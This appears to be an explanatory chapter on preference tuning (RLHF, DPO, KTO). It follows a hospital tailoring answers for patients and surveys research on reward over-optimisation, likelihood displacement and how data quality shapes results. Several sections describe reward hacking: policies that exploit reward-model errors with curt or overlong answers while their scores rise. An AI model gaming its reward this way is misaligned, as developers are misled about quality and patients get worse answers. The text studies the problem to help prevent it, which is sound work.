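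OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and chose them by a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers had no strict pass mark, but they looked for an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They also looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, so they were partly selecting people who already judged responses as they did.

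Nineteen contractors, fewer than half the group, answered a voluntary survey about their background, so the results are only a rough guide. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased on two tests of stereotypes.

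Preference training initially made the models worse at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning largely solved this, and worked better than increasing β. A developer who tunes a model for patients should check for similar losses in skills that the patients' comparisons didn't cover.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same companies. These raters took no screening test and produced none of the training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. In another test, reward models predicted raters' choices 72.4% of the time when those raters had contributed to the models' training data, and 69.6% of the time when they hadn't. So the models had learned more than a few individuals' quirks. But the new raters were similar contractors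 doing the same paid job, and the results don't show that patients, or people who dislike chatbots, would agree with them.

The researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT also reflected their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. The customers who supplied the prompts had mostly joined from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. The researchers said they had aligned the model to a particular group for a particular application, and didn't claim that this was the right group. They thought no model could satisfy everyone at once, and suggested models that adapt to different groups' preferences. They also suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority when a response particularly affects that minority.

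The instructions to raters also changed what "preferred" meant. The researchers asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome.

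### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Suppose patients usually prefer answers with shorter sentences because, in the pairs they saw, the shorter sentences were clearer. A reward model may learn to score short sentences highly even when they are no clearer. Training would then reward the policy for cutting further, until it writes: "Sugar high. It happens. We help." This answer, C, leaves out the three-month average, the comparison with a target and what to do next. Patients never saw an answer like it, so the pairs contain no example of one being rejected.

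This is called reward over-optimisation, and a small calculation modelled on one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how it can happen. Suppose the reference model writes A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. The reward model scores A at 1.39, B at 0 and C at 2, but patients would score C at −1, below both A and B. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy to these invented figures.

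| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score from the reward model | Average score from patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| β = 1 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.5 | 83% | 5% | 12% | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| β = 0.1 | 5% | about 0% | 95% | 1.97 | −0.88 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces B with A, but stronger training replaces A with C. The reward model's average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the last row.

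Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called "gold". They used 100,000 comparisons made by this model to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

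The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For PPO, the gold score closely followed this curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That is discouraging for a small clinic, but these comparisons covered a wide range of tasks, and a clinic that answers one kind of question might need fewer.

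Gao and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of error. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would still raise the gold score, but by less than expected. They attributed the fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, where what the reward model learned no longer holds. For example, in other experiments they had seen policies give very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

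In this set-up, the KL penalty stopped the policy from moving further, but the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their gold model also doesn't capture the gap between what raters choose and what they really want, so the problem may be worse in practice.

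Later research found that the decline is common but not inevitable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can be numerically wrong but harmless, for instance if it adds the same amount to every score. Errors do damage when they favour responses the policy can learn to produce, as with C.

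People tailoring a model also need to know how much training a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible improvement that grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If this is right, ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

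The researchers tested how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The score grew about as slowly as predicted, even when random noise had reversed a third of the choices. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The results support caution with a small dataset, but they don't establish a precise limit for a particular audience.

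Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the problem more directly. If patients see C next to A, they will reject C, and the next reward model can learn that sentences can be too short. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparison data that cover the responses the policy is likely to write after training. However, each round seems to help less than the one before. Gao and colleagues calculated that the benefit of spreading the same amount of training over k rounds grows with log k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining.

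Developers also need a measure that the policy hasn't trained against. The hospital could save versions of the policy throughout training and ask patients who weren't raters to compare the versions' answers. Nurses could check the same answers for missing facts. Reading the highest-scoring responses would also help, since something like C would appear there first.

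## How DPO trains on the pairs directly

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy generates no text during training, so a developer needs only the pairs, the policy and the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the objective that RLHF uses.

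### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

With perfect training, RLHF would arrive at this policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula gives the best policy for a known reward r. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards, to find the reward for which a known policy would be the best one. Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

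The first term is easy to compute, because software can calculate the probability that each model gives to a response. The second term is not, because Z(x) adds up a contribution from every response the model could write to the prompt, and there are far too many to sum.

But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

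r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))

In the HbA1c example, β was 1, the reference model wrote A and B half the time each, and the best policy wrote A 80% of the time. The formula then gives log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) = 0.47 + 0.92 = 1.39, the same gap in scores that produced the policy.

Nobody knows π* at the start of training. The last step is therefore to put the policy being trained, π, in its place, and to adjust π until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. The right-hand side is then the margin:

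margin = β [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the margin in place of the difference between two scores. In effect, the policy also serves as the reward model. Its score for a response is β times the change in the response's log-probability since training began. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

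### What one update does

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor β σ(−margin) scales both changes. As in the reward model's gradient, σ(−margin) weights each pair, so the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The table shows some invented cases for a pair in which patients preferred A to B, with β = 0.1.

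| Case | Change in log-probability of A | Change in log-probability of B | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| A rises and B falls | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.08 | 0.654 | 0.48 |
| Both fall, B further | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| A falls and B rises | −5 | +5 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

The loss always starts at 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are identical and the margin is zero. In the second row, A has become 1.65 times as likely as before and B about three-quarters as likely, but the loss has barely moved because β is small. To reach a margin of 1.39, at which the policy predicts that 80% of patients choose A, the odds of A against B have to grow about a million-fold at β = 0.1 but only double at β = 2. A small β therefore keeps the updates strong until the policy is far from the reference model.

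If ten patients judge the pair and eight choose A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, as it was for the reward model. If only one patient judges it, a larger margin always lowers the loss for that pair. The shrinking weight, conflicting pairs and the end of training then limit how far the policy moves.

As the weight of easy pairs shrinks, a few hard pairs come to hold much of the total weight. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) added up the weights of 1,000 pairs over training. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of the pairs held 11–12% of the total, so the weights were nearly equal. After three passes, the top tenth held 52% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 44% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Some of those pairs probably taught the model something difficult. But a careless click also looks like a hard pair,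 because a model that has learned what patients like will keep ranking the two responses the other way. The same happens with the honest choice of a patient who disagrees with the rest.

The same study also found that when two responses begin with the same words, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in the DPO gradient for a typical pair were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT on the preferred response alone. This mostly helps with tailoring, because training acts on what distinguishes the two responses. Pairs with little wording in common would benefit less.

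### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In the third row of the table, A has become only 37% as likely as it was, although patients preferred it. The loss is still lower than in the second row, where A became more likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between A's change and B's. In the third row, B's likelihood has fallen further than A's.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even as the loss goes down. A developer can easily miss it. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, the preference accuracy implied by DPO's objective counts a pair as correct if the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Accuracy can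 therefore be perfect while every preferred response becomes less likely.

Displacement is often harmless. If the probability response A loses goes to other plain, reassuring answers, patients will be just as happy. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and they call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers.

They produced the catastrophic kind in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model replied with a single token to say whether it agreed. After some SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from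 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "No" and "Never".

This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. An update that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" favours tokens that lie in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two vectors share, including the meaning of refusal. The resulting direction may point towards tokens that are unrelated to "No" or mean the opposite.

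The same thing happened with whole responses. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts, had a model write two responses to each, and trained it to prefer refusals, with no other goal. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and the only preference to learn from was for one refusal over another. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

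A hospital could end up with similar data. If its model already writes warm, plain explanations, patients will usually be choosing between two that differ only slightly. Nobody has shown that training on such pairs would make the model's explanations cold or technical, but the refusal experiment is a good reason to check.

Razin and colleagues also developed a score for how similarly a model represents two responses internally. When they trained on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the preferred responses' log-probability always fell more in the sets with higher similarity scores. In the sets with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls.

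In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. That matters for any audience that likes brevity, including the patients who chose A over the longer B. *ChainPrune* (2026), which covers long written-out reasoning, also reports that reasoning got worse when DPO trained models to prefer short answers to long ones. Razin and colleagues adjusted their score for length before filtering data with it, so that they wouldn't remove pairs just because the audience had picked the shorter answer.

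### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so other responses gain whatever probability A and B lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes much of this shift to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability towards whatever was already most likely under the model. Ren and Sutherland had described this effect earlier.

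Suppose that at some point in a rejected response the model gives "above" a 70% chance of being the next word, "higher" 20%, "over" 9% and "exceeding" 1%, and that the response uses "exceeding". Lowering the log-probability of "exceeding" raises the raw score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, so "above" gains most. A step that cuts "exceeding" from 1% to 0.2% raises "above" to 80% but lowers "higher" to 14% and "over" to 6%, even though nobody rejected either word. Training also pushes up the probability of the preferred response, but a long rejected response produces many changes like this one, and because the model uses the same weights everywhere, their effects spread to similar passages in the preferred response.

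*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found this pattern in models that write code. Under DPO, preferred responses, rejected responses and variants of both all became less likely, while the model's single most likely output became more likely. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred responses became more likely, as intended, but so did a response that nobody had preferred and that SFT had already made likely. So when DPO makes some of the responses an audience liked less likely, the model may well revert to outputs that were already likely before DPO. This is one reason to start from a model whose usual outputs are already close to what the audience wants.

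Researchers don't fully agree on what causes displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on a single pair moved both responses in the right direction and hardly affected unrelated ones. The paper suggests that displacement may arise when updates for one pair affect the responses in another. Razin and colleagues' experiments with one prompt show that this interaction isn't necessary, at least over a longer run with two nearly synonymous responses. Both causes could operate in an ordinary dataset.

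Once the likelihood of a preferred response starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The experiment doesn't prove that displacement caused the decline, and the very small β of 0.01 probably made matters worse. But a developer who kept training because the loss was still falling would have ended up with a worse model than the original.

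Pipano and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why β protects less here than its role in the RLHF objective suggests. They show that the same DPO loss follows from a weaker objective that penalises changes only to the responses in the dataset. The loss for a pair does not depend on what happens to any other response. Their alternative loss constrains a response more strongly as it becomes less likely. With this loss, the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout, though plain DPO did slightly better after one pass.

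A simpler remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards raising the probability of the preferred response. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and adding the SFT term made that of the preferred response rise. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals, but that keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used an SFT term with a length-adjusted form of DPO. The implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed within 0.08 of zero while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2, so nearly all of the margin still came from pushing the rejected responses down. The SFT term seems to have kept the preferred responses in place, although there was no run without it for comparison.

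Whichever remedy they choose, developers can record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately during training with almost no overhead. They still need to read some new responses, because they can't tell from the log-probabilities whether the displacement is benign.

### How good the two responses need to be

A developer with a limited budget must choose between spending it on better preferred responses and on clearer contrasts between preferred and rejected ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the preferred response matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of them. They measured the results mainly with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare responses with those of a strong baseline, and used scores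 corrected for response length.

The untuned model scored 12.7. When the best response was the preferred one, the tuned model scored between 33.6 and 36.5 on UltraFeedback prompts, whichever of the other four responses was the rejected one. When the worst response was the rejected one, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the preferred response improved.

Pan and colleagues then separated the effect of the preferred responses' quality from that of the gap between the two responses in each pair. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1–8.7 points. Widening the gap added 3.0–4.6 points, but the preferred responses in those pairs were also somewhat better. When the preferred responses were identical and only the rejected ones changed, widening the gap added just 0.8–1.4 points.

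*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. The paper's clearest demonstration used the number of bold section headings. The untuned model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 5.9 per response.

| Training | Bold headings per response afterwards |
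|---|---|
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both responses | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three headings, fewer than it already used. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it ended up making nearly every word a heading, though no response in the data had more than three.

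I think this is the most important result about DPO data for tailoring. A pair shows which of two answers is better, but not how far the model should go in that direction. If patients prefer an answer with two technical terms to one with five, the model may learn to avoid technical terms altogether, even if two was about right. It would help to include pairs that show an answer can also be too simple, such as a good explanation preferred to an oversimplified one.

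Geng and colleagues also tested ordinary quality, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3, the project whose pairs the Dicta team translated into Hebrew. For Tülu's own preference data, GPT-4o chose between responses from strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used no judge and always preferred the response of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training on these pairs raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu's data. With a similar pair of small Llama models, the tuned model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better of the two Llamas scored only 75.7.

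Pan and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to write much better responses than the preferred ones in its data. The mathematics result is hard to reconcile with that as a general rule. But the two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, even training on pairs of a low-ranked response and the worst one doubled the untuned model's score. Geng and colleagues found that preferred responses much weaker than the model's own brought smaller gains, and that the benefit of better ones levelled off once they were about as good as the model's own. The benefit of a wider quality gap between preferred and rejected responses also levelled off, at about 0.55 points on a five-point scale.

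A hospital can therefore start with preferred answers that are only about as good as the model's current ones, as long as the rejected answers are clearly worse in the respect that matters to patients. Buying preferred answers from a much stronger model may not help. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, and the training made it worse. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, and the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour that both responses shared.

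All these studies measured quality in general, with benchmarks and model judges, and none tested a particular audience.

### Pairs that are nearly ties

Real audiences often prefer one response only slightly over another. In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs have ratings less than one point apart. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided the dataset into three groups by rating difference, trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that results got steadily worse as the ratings got closer. This fits with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar responses cause displacement, although two responses can have similar ratings without resembling each other.

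Pang and colleagues kept the close pairs. They ran DPO on the clear pairs first, then SFT on the preferred responses from the closest 7,387. For Llama-3-8B, this gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 14.4, compared with 9.4 for plain DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, plain DPO did better, with 20.4% against 16.6%. The results also depended heavily on how many pairs they treated as close. Applying SFT to about half the pairs lowered the AlpacaEval score to 3.8.

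Language models produced the ratings in this experiment. With human raters, a near-tie may instead reflect a divided audience. If 52% of patients prefer one answer and 48% the other, SFT on the winner trains the model to imitate that answer as though every patient had preferred it.

### Ratings without pairs

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which doesn't form a pair. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can use these ratings because it needs only a prompt, one response and a label of desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, it measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the reference model, but it compares that change with an estimated baseline instead of a second response. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work on how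 people weigh gains and losses inspired its loss function.

KTO suits a hospital that has thousands of rated answers but no comparisons. Its advantage is less clear when pairs are available. In Pang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, KTO scored 4.3 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, KTO scored slightly higher, with 6.03 out of 10 to DPO's 5.94. These tests used paired data, so they don't show how KTO performs on the single ratings it was designed for.

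### DPO as a commercial service

OpenAI runs DPO on text for customers, and recommends it for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. The customer uploads a file in which each line holds one pair. The main parts of a line are the conversation so far, labelled "input", and the two responses, labelled "preferred_output" and "non_preferred_output". In OpenAI's example, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred response describes the clouds and sunshine and gives the high and low temperatures, while the other says only that it isn't particularly cold.

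The two outputs in a pair must be alternative versions of the conversation's last message, so a customer can't use a pair to compare two whole consultations. The format also has no field for who made the choice, so a hospital that wanted separate models for patients and nurses would have to sort the pairs itself and run two fine-tuning jobs.

Customers can set β from 0 to 2 or leave it to OpenAI. OpenAI also advises running SFT on some or all of the preferred responses first. Rafailov and colleagues recommended the same when the pairs come from another model, because it brings the reference model closer to the data. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many responses in any category fail. These tests wouldn't detect an explanation that patients like but misunderstand.

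OpenAI is closing the service. New users can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027 or the base model's shutdown, whichever comes first. Tuned models keep working until their base model shuts down, which is scheduled for January 14, 2027 for gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. A customer who tuned either model on January 6 could use it for about a week.

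Microsoft (2026) has a longer timetable for customers who had started fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its platform by March 31, 2026. They can keep training gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini until Microsoft retires the base models, and can use the tuned versions for another year. The timetable covers fine-tuning in general, so customers need to check that it includes DPO for the model they want.

The alternative is to download an open-weight model and run DPO on owned or rented hardware, as most of these studies did with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Pipano and colleagues kept the cost down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Developers who run DPO themselves have to do the safety testing, but they also decide how long the tuned model stays in use.

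## How RLHF and DPO use preferred and rejected responses differently

RLHF and DPO can start from the same preference pairs and apply the same loss to them. RLHF uses that loss to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's responses, while DPO uses it to train the policy directly. The table shows how both methods use the hospital's choices, including the HbA1c pair, for which eight in ten patients preferred the plain answer A to the technical answer B.

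| | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response B | The reward model scores B and similar answers lower; the policy never trains on B's text | The policy makes B's exact words less likely |
| An answer that is in no pair | Gets a score, which may be wrong | Gets no score, but its probability can change as a side effect |
| A mislabelled pair | Distorts the scores, and through them the answers the policy learns to write | Pushes the policy the wrong way on that pair and on similar text |
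| A change in patients' taste | Needs new choices, a new reward model and more reinforcement learning | Needs new choices and another DPO run |
| What remains afterwards | The tuned model and a reward model | The tuned model, which still provides an implicit score |

### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose patients prefer response A and reject response B, which is more technical. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, so if it never writes anything as technical as B, the patients' rejection of B hardly affects it. DPO lowers the probability of B whether or not the model would ever have written it, and this can make A less likely too.

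The methods differ most on answers outside the dataset. Suppose the reference model writes A and B 49% of the time each, and the curt answer C, "Sugar high. It happens. We help.", 2% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss for the HbA1c pair is lowest when A is four times as likely as B. A policy that writes A 78.4% of the time, B 19.6% and C 2% and one that writes A 8% of the time, B 2% and C 90% both minimize the loss, because C isn't in the pair.

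In RLHF, the KL penalty would be about 0.19 for the sensible policy and 3.2 for the one that nearly always writes C. The second policy would score higher on the objective only if the reward model gave C more than 4.5, compared with 1.39 for A. That can happen when a reward model is badly wrong, but the RLHF objective at least penalizes the move towards C.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved a general version of this. Every policy that RLHF can produce from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimise that loss. They also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.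 Real DPO runs start at the reference model and usually stop long before reaching a policy as extreme as 90% C.

Good answers can also be missing from the data. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no direct way to make such an answer more likely. RLHF can reward one if the policy happens to generate it and the reward model gives it a high score.

### What a developer can check afterwards

A hospital can test its reward model by measuring how often it correctly predicts the choices of patients who contributed no training data. If patients' tastes change, the hospital can retrain the reward model and use it to pick the best of several answers from the policy, without first retraining the policy.

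After DPO, the hospital can still compute a response's implicit score and test that score on new patients in the same way. This requires the tuned model, the reference model, and access to the probabilities each assigns to any given text.

The implicit score is usually less reliable than an explicit reward model's. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate on new responses from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

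Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each score depends on wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from the language model's internal representation of it, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. The implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one reassuring explanation may not raise the score of another that says the same thing in different words, and may even lower it. A hospital that wants to score leaflets in a second language should therefore prefer a separate reward model.

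A good implicit score also doesn't mean that the model can write good answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to distinguish correct from incorrect routes through a network of points. Its implicit score picked the correct route 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the model couldn't write any correct routes itself. Patients therefore need to judge what a DPO model writes, even if its score predicts their choices well.

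### When both methods lead to the same policy

With unlimited data and perfect training, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices, the pairs cover the responses that matter, and both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough to represent the right answer. With a small dataset of audience preferences, all of these conditions can fail.

The Bradley–Terry model fails if patients' preferences form cycles or if the raters want different things. RLHF and DPO then fit the same wrong formula and may still agree on a policy that doesn't represent the patients. Coverage fails whenever the policy can drift towards something like C.

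The flexibility of the policy is harder to judge. A language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible responses, so it can't set the probability of each one independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses an extreme case to show what can go wrong, a policy with only one adjustable number, θ. The policy chooses among three answers, whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is 0, so each answer has a one-in-three chance.

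The second answer is the best. But if nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO has to raise θ to match the raters' preference for the first over the third, which also makes the second answer less likely. With β = 2, the second answer's share falls from 33% to about 19%, and the average true score falls from 2 to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ and raise the second answer's share to about 45%. If most comparisons were between the first two answers, DPO would also lower θ.

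The outcome in this example depends on which answers the developer happened to pair most often. No rater made a mistake, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A large model has far more freedom than this one, but freezing most of its weights and training a small LoRA adapter removes some of that freedom. It seems wise to spread comparisons across the kinds of answer that matter, instead of collecting thousands that show the same contrast.

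Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the data. These numbers absorb the part of the preferences that the policy can't represent, so that part doesn't distort the rest. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Nobody has tested AuxDPO on a particular audience's preferences.

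RLHF has the opposite weakness, since it depends on a good enough reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is. If both models are too limited, either method can do better. Shi, Song and colleagues tested this with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, freezing half of the policy's layers or most of the reward model's. The results matched the theory, though the models were very small by current standards.

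Another result in the same paper matters more for small audiences. People often judge answers by a few features, such as length, tone and jargon, out of the many that a model represents. If k of d features matter, a reward model's error can shrink roughly in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of pairs. DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n, because the policy has to learn how each word affects the rest of the answer as well as what people like. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 35, compared with 1,000 for d. The proof covers a simplified task with two-token answers and leaves out constants, so these figures don't predict how much a reward model would reduce the data needed. But in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs about safety and answer quality, the explicit reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit score, especially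 when pairs were scarce.

### Early head-to-head comparisons

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. The gap was much larger on programming-contest problems, where a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% after PPO, 15.2% after SFT and none after DPO. However, PPO's reward on those problems came from running the code against tests, and hospitals have no comparable test for whether an explanation is reassuring.

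PPO also took skill to get right. On a set of introductory programming problems, the researchers' first version of it cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised the rate to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method, using the same preference pairs from each of five datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO overall. It was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

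The choice of dataset mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference tuning. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, produced the lowest average and cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. This is a strong reason for a team with limited time to work on its preference pairs before comparing algorithms.

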